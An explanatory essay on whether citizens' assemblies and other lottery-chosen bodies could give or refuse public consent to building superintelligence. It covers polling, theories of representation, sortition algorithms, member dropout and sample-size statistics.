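# Citizens' assemblies and consensus conferences as bodies that could authorize superintelligence

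## What these bodies are and what authorizing superintelligence would mean

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* for the public to sign. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until it also has "strong public buy-in". The institute's newsletter issue *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories, along with Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who come from opposite sides of American politics. The count later passed 71,000.

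The Statement contains no procedure for establishing public buy-in, and its drafters left open which public they meant, how much support would count as strong, and who would measure it. The signatures can't establish buy-in, since the people who signed chose themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes both conditions and sets out a draft treaty to show what such a prohibition could look like. The institute expects superintelligence to be catastrophic if it comes soon. The treaty would ban the largest AI training runs and put an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changing the agreement, so that it can adapt quickly. That is a sensible way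 to run a ban between rival powers, but it leaves the decision with governments, each of which could judge public buy-in as it likes.

One candidate for the missing procedure is a body of ordinary people, chosen by lottery, who hear from experts and debate before they decide. Public authorities have convened hundreds of these bodies since the 1980s, on subjects from hospital sites to abortion law. The claim that one of them could give or refuse consent to superintelligence on everyone's behalf is much stronger than any claim needed to justify using one for a hospital site.

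### Why the question goes to the whole public

Definitions of superintelligence vary a little. The Future of Life Institute sets the bar at outperforming *all* humans, and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the word usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The word gained a second meaning in the United States in September 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order uses the existing legal definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, including programs that recommend films. An American who gets a ballot or an invitation letter about "super intelligence" could reasonably think it concerns the chatbot on their phone, so anyone putting the question to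 the public would have to define the term.

The case for asking everyone starts from the fact that everyone would bear the consequences. The concerns behind the Statement include economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, loss of human control and possibly extinction. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of future AI causing human extinction at around 10%. People who never use AI would face that risk along with its builders. DemocracyNext, an organization that promotes citizens' assemblies, argues that decisions about AI's effect on society are political and social as well as technical. It also argues that a lottery is a way to share out these decisions, since nobody can take part in all of them.

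Refusing to authorize superintelligence would also affect everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and the world would lose great benefits, including in medicine. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, so he has an obvious interest in the answer. But if he is even partly right, a body that refuses would also impose risks or lost benefits on people who are not members of it.

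Amodei wants to slow down, and so, judging by what they signed, do many people in the industry. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July open letter signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It said that "society at large" may need the option to buy time. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favorably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Karpf asked why the head of the company then winning the race should be the one to set its speed.

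For now, the companies largely do set it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page accord that six companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and leaves the companies to police themselves.

### What polls can and cannot settle

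Opinion polls are the cheapest way to check for public buy-in, and pollsters asked Americans about the pace of AI several times in 2026. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of 2,140 adults said it was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Majorities in both parties were worried, though more Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%).

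Two polls found majorities for slowing or stopping AI development, but the size of the majority depends a good deal on how the question is worded. In mid-September, CBS News and YouGov asked what companies should do about the speed of AI research and development; 12% chose stopping and 43% slowing down. About a week later, Quinnipiac University offered similar choices but added the words "until their safety can be evaluated", and 30% chose stopping and 47% slowing down. Some of the 22-point gap between the combined totals may come from differences in method or from the week's news, but it is far outside the margins of error, and the added clause is the most likely cause. Someone who needed to show strong or weak public feeling could choose the wording accordingly.

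None of the five questions mentioned superintelligence, let alone asked whether respondents would permit it under some set of safeguards. Respondents also answer in seconds, using whatever they already know. Selecting people at random, briefing them and having them discuss the issue is meant to find out what people would think after looking into it. There is also a political argument for trying this. In AP-NORC's poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, a larger share than trusted either party over the other.

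### Three kinds of mini-public

Sortition means choosing members by lottery instead of by election or appointment. A mini-public is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery, who learn about, discuss and judge a public question.

Organizers usually draw members by lot from a pool of volunteers, using quotas to make the panel resemble the population. This method is known as stratified selection. Scientific American's *Citizens’ Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy* gives the example of Climate Assembly UK, which chose its 110 members from 1,727 volunteers. About 80% of people in the UK live in urban areas, so the organizers reserved 88 seats for urban residents and 22 for rural ones. They set similar quotas for gender, age, region, education, ethnicity and views on climate change.

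Three kinds of mini-public are most relevant to authorizing superintelligence. In a consensus conference, roughly 10 to 20 lay people question experts in public and write a joint report on a technology. In a citizens' assembly, roughly 50 to 200 people meet over weeks or months and vote on recommendations. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people before and after they receive balanced briefings and discuss the issue in small groups, and the participants don't write a joint report.

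The averages below come from Česnulaitytė, in *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, part of an OECD study of 289 processes between 1986 and October 2019.

| Kind | Average size | Meeting days | First to last meeting | Output | Typical sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus conference | 16 | 4 | 2 weeks | Joint recommendations | Public technology-assessment body |
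| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 | 47 weeks | Detailed recommendations, usually by majority vote | National or provincial government |
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 | Under a week | Opinions before and after | Public authority or university; on AI, also companies |

The OECD counted only 19 consensus conferences, 14 deliberative polls and six citizens' assemblies. The labels are also used inconsistently. Česnulaitytė moved five processes that had been called citizens' assemblies into another category because they looked more like the shorter citizens' jury. The OECD included only processes that a public authority had commissioned, so its count leaves out those that AI companies have sponsored.

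Of the three forms, a deliberative poll has the most people and gives each of them the least time. A citizens' assembly gives its members nearly 19 days, enough to call extra witnesses and draft in detail, at an average cost of about €1.8 million. Consensus conferences fit the subject most closely because they were designed for technology, but they are also the smallest of the three and, for the most part, the oldest. They began in Denmark and peaked there in the late 1990s. Česnulaitytė finds that deliberation on technology in general was common between 1995 and 2005 and has since declined.

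All three produce recommendations or measured opinions. None of them, in its standard form, produces a decision that anyone has to obey.

### Four powers

A mini-public could hold any of four powers over the building of superintelligence.

It could *advise*. The members report, and the government or company does what it likes with the report.

An assembly could *force an official reply*. The OECD's outline of a good process ends with the public authority responding to each recommendation and giving its reasons. Where the law requires that reply, officials can still reject every recommendation, but they have to do so on the public record.

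It could *veto*. Building is lawful unless the members stop it.

Or it could *authorize*. Building is unlawful until the members permit it.

The last two powers differ when the body fails to reach a decision, though a firm no ends the matter under either. Suppose 100 members split 50 to 50, and using either power takes a majority. The project goes ahead if the members hold a veto, because there is no majority to stop it, but it stays illegal if they hold the power to authorize, because there is no majority to permit it. The same is true if the body runs out of time or is never convened.

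*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) presents the nearest published scheme, a ladder for transferring power over AI decisions, developed partly by analogy with the levels of self-driving cars. At level 0 a company or government decides alone. At level 1 a democratic process informs the decision. At level 2 the process produces a complete decision that takes effect by default, but the company or government can still amend or veto it. At level 3 the decision is binding. At level 4 a binding process starts automatically when some condition arises, and at level 5 citizens also control when and how such processes happen.

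Advice is level 1, and so is advice that requires a reply. A citizens' veto and a power to authorize would both be level 3 or above, because the ladder measures how much power has changed hands, not what happens by default, even though the default matters a great deal for superintelligence.

Authorization is the most demanding of the four. It presupposes a prohibition, which a group of citizens drawn by lot cannot create. A legislature or a treaty has to do that first, and then somebody has to enforce it. Authorization also makes the members answerable for exposing billions of others to a new danger, whereas a refusal leaves people roughly where they were, without whatever benefits superintelligence would have brought them. A mistaken refusal can be reversed at the next meeting if nobody elsewhere has built superintelligence in the meantime, but a mistaken permission might be impossible to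 reverse.

Requiring the body's approval would also put it under more pressure from developers, who under a veto would be content if it never met. Companies with enormous sums at stake would have strong reason to influence who its members are and what they hear. Ovadya and colleagues, who favor giving citizens more power over AI, warn that giving more power to a deficient process risks "binding to a poorly made decision". The deficiencies they list include uninformed participants, poor representation and weakness against adversaries.

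Even a well-made decision to authorize superintelligence would meet only one of the Statement's two conditions. Lay members can judge which risks they would accept for which benefits, but they cannot supply the other condition, a scientific consensus on safety, and someone would have to tell them whether one existed.

### What the evidence has to answer

The case for letting a mini-public authorize superintelligence depends on a few questions, and experience with earlier bodies offers some evidence on each.

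To authorize superintelligence, an assembly would first need to represent the public. Climate Assembly UK's members matched the country's population on seven traits, but resembling people is different from having their permission to decide for them, and it isn't obvious that any number of quotas would provide that permission. The members also need information, and the companies that want to build the most advanced systems hold much of the knowledge about them. Whoever picks the witnesses and writes the question may have more influence on the verdict than the members do.

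Most mini-publics have only advised governments, some of which have followed the advice while others have dropped it. In a few places, the law gives such bodies a firmer role. Public acceptance of their decisions is less certain than their legal force. People who trust neither party on AI will not necessarily trust a hundred strangers, especially if they never heard about the meeting or if the verdict goes against them.

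An assembly in one country has no authority over a data center in another. Fortune (2023) published a proposal for a global assembly on AI alongside local ones, but this would raise all the other questions again on a larger scale.

Finally, permission may need renewing, because consent to one level of AI ability may not cover the next. Ovadya and colleagues allow for decisions that bind for a fixed period, such as two years, or until a model passes a particular benchmark. A benchmark rule would require a new decision to continue at each capability milestone, meaning a defined level of AI ability. The average citizens' assembly has taken 47 weeks from its first meeting to its last, and AI companies now release new models several times in that period.

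## Whether a group drawn by lot can consent for everyone else

Consent normally comes from the person who will bear the consequences. A surgeon asks the patient and doesn't operate if the patient refuses. European data protection law applies a similar idea to companies that want people's personal data. It requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, *From Clicks to Consensus*, 2026).

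Individual consent can't work for superintelligence. The worst risks would fall on everyone together, so nobody could accept them for themselves alone, and requiring everyone to agree would let any one of eight billion people stop the project. Somebody therefore has to decide for others. In a democracy that is usually a legislature, whose members are elected and can be voted out. Members of a citizens' assembly are chosen by lot, and voters can't remove them. They can claim instead that they resemble the population and have studied the question, which may or may not entitle them to consent for everyone else.

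### What makes someone a representative

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin argued in 1967 that people use the word "representation" for several different things, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out. Representatives are authorized if some recognized process gave them their position. They are accountable if the people they represent can punish them, or at least get a response. And they may simply resemble those people, which Pitkin called descriptive representation. (Pitkin's authorization is about how members get their seats. Authorizing superintelligence is something they might do once they have them.)

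Members of a mini-public resemble the population, which elected politicians often do not, but they lack the authorization and the degree of accountability that elections give politicians. They go home when the meetings end, and voters cannot remove them.

A lottery can count as a form of authorization, and several theorists treat it as one, but it only settles who gets the seats. Someone must first have decided that the winners should hold this power. In *Open Democracy*, Landemore (2020) distinguishes tacit from explicit authorization by a majority. For example, a country could explicitly authorize an assembly on superintelligence by voting in a referendum to set it up and be bound by its answer. The members would then have an indirect mandate, much as judges do. That is probably the best reply to people who ask where the members got their power, though it only works for those who had a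 vote in the referendum.

Accountability is harder to provide. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes between punishing representatives and having them explain what they decided and why. Members of a mini-public can give such explanations. Mansbridge also argues that people have less need to monitor a representative who already wanted what they want. Defenders of sortition need a random sample to want roughly what the wider public wants.

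### The case for choosing by lot

Elections may give the public less of a say than they appear to. Landemore (2017), in *Deliberative Democracy as Open, Not (Just) Representative Democracy*, cites the political theorist Bernard Manin's observation that representative government replaced the Athenian citizen's ability to hold office with the mere ability to consent to power. Landemore also argues that elected government, even with universal suffrage and equal votes, fails three of the political scientist Robert Dahl's five tests of democracy, because it doesn't ensure that citizens take an effective part in decisions, control the agenda or understand the issues. If that is right, a parliament's permission for superintelligence would also be a weak form of consent, especially if no party had campaigned on the subject.

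Landemore's alternative relies on unelected representatives, including members of assemblies drawn by lot. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero goes further in *Lottocracy*, which proposes single-issue legislatures chosen by lottery and advised by experts. The outline in *Alexander Guerrero’s new book* (2024) presents the system as good for equality, accountability, "representation without excessive deference" and the quality of decisions.

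One attraction of a lottery is that everyone has the same chance of being picked. In a country of 50 million adults, each would have a 1 in 500,000 chance of joining an assembly of 100. The political theorists Cristina Lafont and Nadia Urbinati reply in *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024) that an equal chance of power is not the same as equal power. In Pénigaud de Mourgues's summary of their argument in *The Oasis and the Mirage*, a lottery equalizes the probability of exercising unilateral power over others, whereas in an election all the voters exercise some power together. This seems right. The lottery is a fair way to hand out the seats, but that doesn't explain why the other 49,999,900 adults should be bound by what the members decide.

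Another attraction is resistance to capture. Landemore told The Nation (*Can “Lottocracy” Save Democracy From Itself*) that members drawn by lot would be harder to buy off because they don't run for office. They don't need campaign money, but a company seeking permission to build superintelligence could offer 100 ordinary people other things, such as well-paid jobs afterwards. Pénigaud de Mourgues, who observed two French citizens' assemblies, thinks nobody yet knows whether members with real power would be more or less open to lobbying than politicians.

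The argument most relevant to consent is that the panel shows what the public would think if it had the information and the time. James Fishkin, the political scientist most closely associated with deliberative polls, gives an example from Japan, where the government was considering a partly private pension system in 2011. Almost 70% of the public supported individual funds in ordinary polls, as did 69% of the sample in a deliberative poll before it deliberated. Support in the sample fell to 29% after participants understood that they would carry the investment risk themselves. Fishkin asks which of these majorities a government should follow, and compares the choice to asking a jury for its verdict before or after the trial.

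Poll answers about superintelligence change a good deal with the wording, so it would be very useful to know whether people would still support or oppose it after a proper briefing. But knowing what people would say is different from having their agreement. A surgeon who is sure that a patient would agree still has to ask, unless the patient is unconscious. The public is also able to answer, and a government could ask it.

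### The objection from blind deference

Lafont made the best-known case against giving mini-publics the final say. *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory* (Lafont 2017) argues that defenders of mini-publics rely on two claims that undermine each other: that the panel is a mirror of the people, and that deliberation is a filter that improves their opinions.

Suppose that 60 of an assembly's 100 members vote to permit superintelligence. That the members were better informed is a weak reason for people who weren't picked to accept the result, because experts are better informed still. A panel that included some foreigners, or excluded people with a stake in the result, might also judge better than one that mirrors the citizenry. And if uninformed opinion deserves no hearing, it is hard to see why anyone should be allowed to vote in elections.

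The other answer, that the members are people like you, doesn't show which side you would have taken, because the 40 who voted no were also like you and heard the same evidence. To find that out, you would have to look into the question yourself, and then you would be trusting your own judgment instead of the panel's. After weeks of briefing, the members also resemble experts more than the public, so Lafont calls it usurpation to present their voice as the people's.

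The panel would be asking everyone else for what Lafont calls blind deference. Deference is blind when you have no reason to expect a decision to match the one you would have reached yourself, given your own interests and values. Superintelligence looks like a clear case. Two people could agree on every fact about it, including the chance of extinction and the likely medical benefits, and still disagree about whether to go ahead because one of them has a dying child.

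Lafont's objection that an outsider has no more reason to side with a panel's majority than with its minority is weaker when the panel is nearly unanimous. If the sample is representative and 90% of its members reach the same view, a person who knows nothing special about their own values has good reason to think they would have reached it too. Lafont conceded something close to this in an exchange with the philosopher Robert Goodin, accepting that citizens who defer to majority rule because it gives them the best chance of getting their way aren't deferring blindly. The objection still applies fully to a 55–45 vote, and to people who already know that their values are unusual.

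Lafont also objects on practical grounds to the philosopher Philip Pettit's proposal to move criminal sentencing from politicians to a commission that would include ordinary citizens. Pettit's concern is that politicians can exploit one horrific crime to win support for harsher penalties. Lafont answers that Europe is safe from a return of the death penalty because its public has settled the matter, and that a panel which learns on the public's behalf leaves everyone else as easy to manipulate as before. An assembly that permitted superintelligence while the public remained unpersuaded would be open to the same backlash.

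### Who the members answer to

*The Lottocratic Mentality* adds that nobody has worked out what members owe to people outside the group. Members are free to speak for themselves if they serve as citizens but ought to answer to someone if they serve as representatives, and Lafont and Urbinati doubt that they can do both at once.

Pénigaud de Mourgues's observations in France partly support this. When researchers asked members of the climate convention whom they represented, the great majority said themselves or people like them. By the end, members distrusted the general public even more than they distrusted the government. They often struggled to explain why they had changed their minds, which is a problem if giving reasons is meant to replace the threat of removal. Pénigaud de Mourgues doesn't conclude that sortition fails, because these assemblies only advised and their design gave members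 little reason to think about the people outside. He also points out that no one has ever settled what elected representatives owe their voters.

Fishkin has replied to Lafont that deference to the group needn't be blind, because a well-run process produces reasons that anyone can read. In the Japanese case, the reason could be stated in one sentence. Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman have also proposed involving everyone else through Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which the government would pay citizens to discuss an issue in local gatherings of about 500. A cheaper version would take place online with automated moderators. No country has held a Deliberation Day, but if nearly everyone took part, few people would have to defer to anyone.

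### Mini-publics as trusted sources of information

Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren offered a more modest defense in 2012, arguing that citizens could use mini-publics as trusted sources on subjects they have no time to study. Warren and Gastil (2015) develop the idea in *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship*. To trust someone sensibly, you need to think that they are competent and that their interests align with yours. Politicians and lobbyists often know a subject well but use that knowledge to defend positions they already hold. Uncommitted citizens have less of a position to defend but know little. Choosing citizens by lot and then briefing them is meant to produce people who are informed and have no position to defend.

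In the US state of Oregon, the Citizens' Initiative Review brings together about two dozen voters, drawn by lot, for several days to study a ballot measure. The state mails their one-page statement to every household with a registered voter. In 2010, one panel considered a measure on mandatory minimum prison sentences that had nearly 70% support, and opposed it 21–3. In an online experiment, two-thirds of voters who hadn't read the panel's statement favored the measure, compared with 40% of those who had.

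This is almost exactly Pettit's problem, and the panel dealt with it by informing voters instead of replacing them. Lafont would still object to people who copy a panel's answer without reading its reasons, since their votes could make 65% support look like 80%. But every voter was free to ignore the panel. Under Ballange's (2024) stricter terms, a mini-public deserves trust only if its deliberations are open to the public throughout and its members can justify the results to people who weren't there.

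None of this supports letting a mini-public authorize superintelligence by itself. Warren and Gastil say that people might sometimes rely on a panel for a decision as well as for information, especially when the panel reaches consensus or a large majority. But voters made the final decision in both of their examples, including British Columbia's assembly on electoral reform, where over 90% of members backed a new voting system and the province then held a referendum on it.

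### Consent assemblies for personal data

Kyi and colleagues have designed a body solely to give or refuse consent for other people. They start from the failure of website consent notices, which few people read. They also point out that individual consent fails when one person's data reveals things about others, as a group photograph does.

A consent assembly begins with a written request that describes the proposed use of data, the reasons for it and its likely effects. A regulator can make the request for a practice common to many companies, or a company can make it for its own plans. A neutral organizer, perhaps the national data protection authority, then draws the members by lot, balancing the group on the usual traits and on how much members care about privacy. Groups with particular concerns, such as people who rely on accessibility features, may get their own assembly. Company representatives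 can make their case, and independent experts in law and technology also speak.

The members can accept the request, reject it or accept it with conditions, such as limits on which companies may collect the data or how long they may keep it. Kyi and colleagues suggest passing on only recommendations that at least 75% of the members support. In the standard version these recommendations are advisory, but a regulator or company that doesn't follow one has to explain why. Kyi and colleagues also imagine laws that would oblige companies to comply.

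After a rejection, the applicant revises the proposal and a new assembly considers it. A new assembly also meets when the technology or the law changes, so an earlier approval can lapse. Individuals who dislike an assembly's decision can opt out of it.

All of this is speculative design, a method in which researchers imagine an institution in detail to see what it would need. Nobody has run a consent assembly. The paper describes two invented cases. In one, an assembly lets websites use data on visitors' behavior to improve their pages but not to run experiments that involve delivering ads. In the other, an assembly refuses to let a start-up train an image generator on photographs that people uploaded years earlier. An outside expert on mini-publics checked the cases for realism, but the researchers made up the members' behavior, so the cases are not evidence of how real members would respond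 to pressure from a company. Kyi and colleagues acknowledge that companies might try to influence the members and that individuals would lose some control over their own data.

To persuade people that others can consent for them, Kyi and colleagues compare the assembly to an elected government and a trade union. But voters and union members generally choose who speaks for them, while people outside a consent assembly don't. The design makes up for this by giving individuals the right to opt out, which lets a person keep their photographs out of a training set, for example, but wouldn't let anyone opt out of living in a world with superintelligence.

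The rule for rejected requests would also cause trouble. If each new assembly had an independent one-in-ten chance of approving the request, a developer who kept applying would probably have permission by the seventh attempt. With data, a later assembly could take that permission back.

### When the decision cannot be undone

The objection that voters can't remove people drawn by lot is weaker when the decision is irreversible. Voters can usually remove a government that permits a disastrous technology, but they couldn't do so after human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Elected politicians would be about as unaccountable for that decision as people drawn by lot, unless voters had been able to choose between parties on the issue beforehand. For either kind of body to be usefully accountable, its members would have to publish their reasons before the decision, while the public could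 still object.

Blind deference is a more serious problem when an assembly decides whether to authorize superintelligence. People who lose an ordinary vote can campaign to reverse it, which makes it easier to live under a decision they never endorsed. Mansbridge has suggested that deference isn't blind if citizens authorized the body and can revoke its power. Lafont rejects this even for ordinary decisions, arguing that people who hand everything to a dictator don't live in a democracy just because they can change their minds later. Once someone has built superintelligence, the right to revoke the assembly's power might be useless.

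The arguments for sortition also cover fewer people than are at risk from superintelligence. Foreigners, young children and people not yet born have no chance of selection for a national assembly. The counterfactual argument has the same limit, because a sample of Canadians shows only what informed Canadians would think. The claim that members reach better-informed judgments avoids this limit, since the quality of a judgment doesn't depend on who is affected by it. Better-informed judgment is a reason to listen to the members, but it doesn't amount to anyone's consent.

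Future people are the hardest case, because no lottery can include them. *How to open representative democracy to the future* describes proposals for a chamber drawn by lot that would legislate for the long term. Its members wouldn't have to win elections, so they might well look further ahead than politicians do, which would make them better guardians for future generations. But a guardian decides what is good for people who can't be asked, and has to defend the decision on those grounds rather than claim that those people consented.

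A group drawn by lot has a better claim to refuse permission on everyone's behalf than to give it. Refusing needs less justification because a mistaken refusal is usually easier to reverse than a mistaken permission. People who wanted approval can bring the question back to a later assembly or to the voters.

An assembly's approval would be easier to defend if voters had to ratify it. Lafont and Urbinati themselves accept a procedure in which citizens can start and ratify a proposal while a mini-public selects and amends what goes on the ballot. This procedure would answer much of the objection for people who could vote in the referendum, but none of it for foreigners, children or future generations.

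## Drawing the members and counting their votes: sample size, volunteers and majorities

Who takes part in a panel considerably affects how closely its verdict matches what an informed public would want, and most participants are among the few people who accepted an invitation. The panel's size and the number of votes needed for approval also affect the match.

### From a letter to a seat

Organizers usually begin by inviting a random sample of the population. Kyi and colleagues put the usual number of invitations at 10,000 to 30,000. German organizers draw towns first and then residents within those towns, according to *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025). In *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, Spada and Peixoto (2025) found a median acceptance rate of 4% across 343 processes in an OECD database. Organizers then use stratified selection to draw the panel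 from the people who accept.

Because people can decline an invitation, the equal chance of serving is only an average. Suppose the organizers in a country of 50 million adults send 20,000 invitations, 4% of recipients accept, and 100 of the 800 volunteers get seats. The average chance of serving is 1 in 500,000, but someone who would certainly accept has about a 1 in 20,000 chance, and someone who would certainly refuse has none.

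Volunteers tend to be older and more educated than the population, as *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) notes. Quotas correct for this, but they give volunteers unequal chances of being selected. If 80 of 100 volunteers have degrees and a panel of ten needs five graduates and five non-graduates, each graduate has a 1 in 16 chance and each non-graduate a 1 in 4 chance.

Quotas overlap because each person counts towards several, such as those for age and region. No known method can quickly determine, for every large pool, whether any panel meets all the quotas. Older software added members one at a time, choosing at random among people who seemed unlikely to break a quota later. It usually found a valid panel but did not control each volunteer's chance of selection. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, tested one such program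 on a pool of 1,727 volunteers for 110 places, the same numbers as Climate Assembly UK. The average volunteer had a 6.4% chance of selection, but some had at most 0.03%. Those with very low chances tended to have many traits that were already common in the pool.

Their own algorithm, LEXIMIN, works with whole panels. It starts with a small collection of panels that each meet every quota, and assigns each panel a probability of being drawn so that the volunteer least likely to be selected has the highest possible chance. It then adds another valid panel that would improve the result and recalculates, stopping when no further panel would help. Once the lowest chance can't go any higher, the algorithm raises the second-lowest, and so on. Finally, it draws one panel at random using the calculated probabilities. For the pool of 1,727, the lowest chance rose to 2.6%.

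For an assembly in Michigan, the organizers turned LEXIMIN's output into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, and drew the three digits live from lottery machines. A volunteer who was on 47 of the panels could see that their chance was 4.7%. An assembly on superintelligence should probably copy this, because the losing side would look for signs of rigging. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) offers an alternative in which every panel that meets the quotas is equally likely to be drawn. After setting the quotas, the organizers make no further choices that might look biased.

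### When members drop out

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which sat from 2016 to 2018 and recommended repealing the constitutional ban on abortion, had 99 seats for ordinary citizens and replaced 53 members. Twenty of those replaced had never come to a meeting, according to the Assembly's *Selection of members*.

Dropouts pull a panel away from its quotas in a fairly predictable way. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) reports higher dropout rates across 25 American and Canadian assemblies among young people, racial minorities, Indigenous people, and people with the least education or less permanent housing. Some organizers keep an entire duplicate panel in reserve, and others recruit extra people from groups they expect to drop out more often. Assos and colleagues instead estimate each member's chance of dropping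 out from past assemblies, simulate many possible sets of dropouts, and choose the reserves who would best restore the quotas on average. In tests on data from real assemblies, this method kept panels closer to their quotas with fewer reserves.

The method assumes that members drop out independently of one another. Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, point out that the topic or the weather can keep many people away at once. They also show that the method can make some volunteers certain of selection, which defeats the purpose of a lottery. Their algorithm prepares for the worst pattern of dropouts within limits that the organizer sets, and keeps every volunteer's chance of selection between a chosen minimum and maximum. Preparing for much worse dropouts than actually happened tended to do more harm than preparing for too few. Correlated dropouts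 seem a real danger for an assembly on superintelligence, because a boycott campaign could remove much of one side in a week.

Replacing members halfway through is awkward because newcomers have missed the earlier evidence. A British energy panel described in *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026) gave its seven replacements a one-day briefing. In Ireland, the chair stopped replacing members two weekends before the end of the abortion discussions and let the assembly shrink to 95.

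### How many members are enough

Suppose for now that organizers draw members completely at random, that nobody refuses, and that nobody changes their mind. None of this is true of a real assembly, but it isolates the effect of size. If a share p of the public favors building superintelligence and the panel has n members, the usual margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

In about 95 of every 100 draws, the share of members in favor will fall within this margin of p. The margin is widest when the public is evenly split. For 100 members it is then 1.96 × √(0.25 / 100), or about 10 percentage points.

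The table also gives the chance that more than half the members favor building when 55% of the public does, calculated by adding the binomial probabilities of every such outcome. The last column gives the chance that a panel of n members includes nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population, which is 0.99ⁿ.

| Members | Margin of error | Chance of a yes majority if 55% of the public is in favor | Chance of missing a 1% group |
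|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 26 points | 55% | 87% |
| 100 | 10 points | 82% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 99.9% | Near zero |

A panel of 14, the size of a typical consensus conference, is barely better than a coin toss at detecting a 55% majority. It ties about 20% of the time, and a tie counts as a refusal if building superintelligence requires the panel's authorization. Even a panel of 100 fails to detect the majority nearly one time in five. A consensus conference may still produce good arguments, but its vote is very weak evidence of what the public thinks.

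Robert Dahl, who first proposed a body of this kind, imagined about 1,000 members. Spada and Peixoto find that the median process in the OECD's database had 40 and only six had more than 800.

Quotas can make a panel more accurate than a purely random one if the traits they cover predict people's opinions. They can also guarantee a seat to a small group if somebody thought of that group beforehand. A permanent body could give small groups seats in turn, as *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) proposes. A world panel would also have to divide its seats among countries. But quotas can't cover every combination of traits. Spada and Peixoto imagine a population with five equal groups each for age, income, education and region, and two for gender. That makes 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 1,250 combinations, so a panel would need at least 1,250 members to include one person of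 each kind.

The strangest assumption is that nobody changes their mind, since changing minds is much of the point of deliberating. Once members start talking, their opinions stop being independent. One persuasive member could sway a whole panel, and a second panel with the same briefing but without that person might vote the other way. Spada and Peixoto therefore treat a mini-public as a single group in a medical trial. An assembly of a thousand people gives one result, and testing whether it would happen again means running several panels separately and comparing them.

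As far as Spada and Peixoto know, nobody has combined independent panels in this way. Combining them would be easier if they answered a yes-or-no question about superintelligence than if they wrote their own proposals, because the answers would be directly comparable. Ten citizens' assemblies at the average cost of €1.8 million would cost about €18 million, which is not much for a decision of this importance. Nine yeses out of ten would be considerably better evidence than a yes from a single assembly.

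### Why a bigger panel does not cure self-selection

Suppose the public is evenly split on superintelligence, but opponents are twice as likely as supporters to accept an invitation. The pool of volunteers will then have two opponents for every supporter, so only a third will be in favor. A large panel drawn at random from that pool will also be very close to one-third supporters.

The same skew can turn a majority of the public into a minority of the volunteers. If 55% of the public is in favor and opponents again volunteer at twice the rate, supporters make up 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.90), or 38%, of the pool. Enlarging the panel then makes it less likely to match the public majority. A panel of 14 would have a yes majority by chance about 12% of the time, a panel of 100 about once in 200 draws, and a panel of 1,000 practically never.

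Demographic quotas don't correct for opponents being more likely to volunteer in every demographic group. If opponents of building superintelligence volunteer twice as often as supporters in every age and education group, a panel can match the census on age and education and still lean heavily against building it.

Nobody knows which way the pool of volunteers would lean. Either enthusiasts or frightened people might be more willing to spend their weekends hearing about AI. Spada and Peixoto cite research by Vincent Jacquet that gives some clues about who would be missing. He found that people declined because they had other commitments, disliked public meetings, doubted their own competence, felt alienated from politics or expected the panel to have no effect. Someone who thinks that the AI companies will do what they like anyway has a reason to decline, and people with that attitude probably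 tend to hold particular views about superintelligence.

Higher pay and real power might persuade more people to come. In *How representative is it really?* (Redman, Spada and Peixoto), Kyle Redman, who designs mini-publics, describes a proposal to pay members of an Australian assembly A$3,000 for eight weekends. Acceptance rates vary between assemblies, reaching 10% in Ireland and 44% at one in Georgia. Compulsory service may not be a complete answer, since American juries are compulsory and still tend to be whiter, older and more educated than the population.

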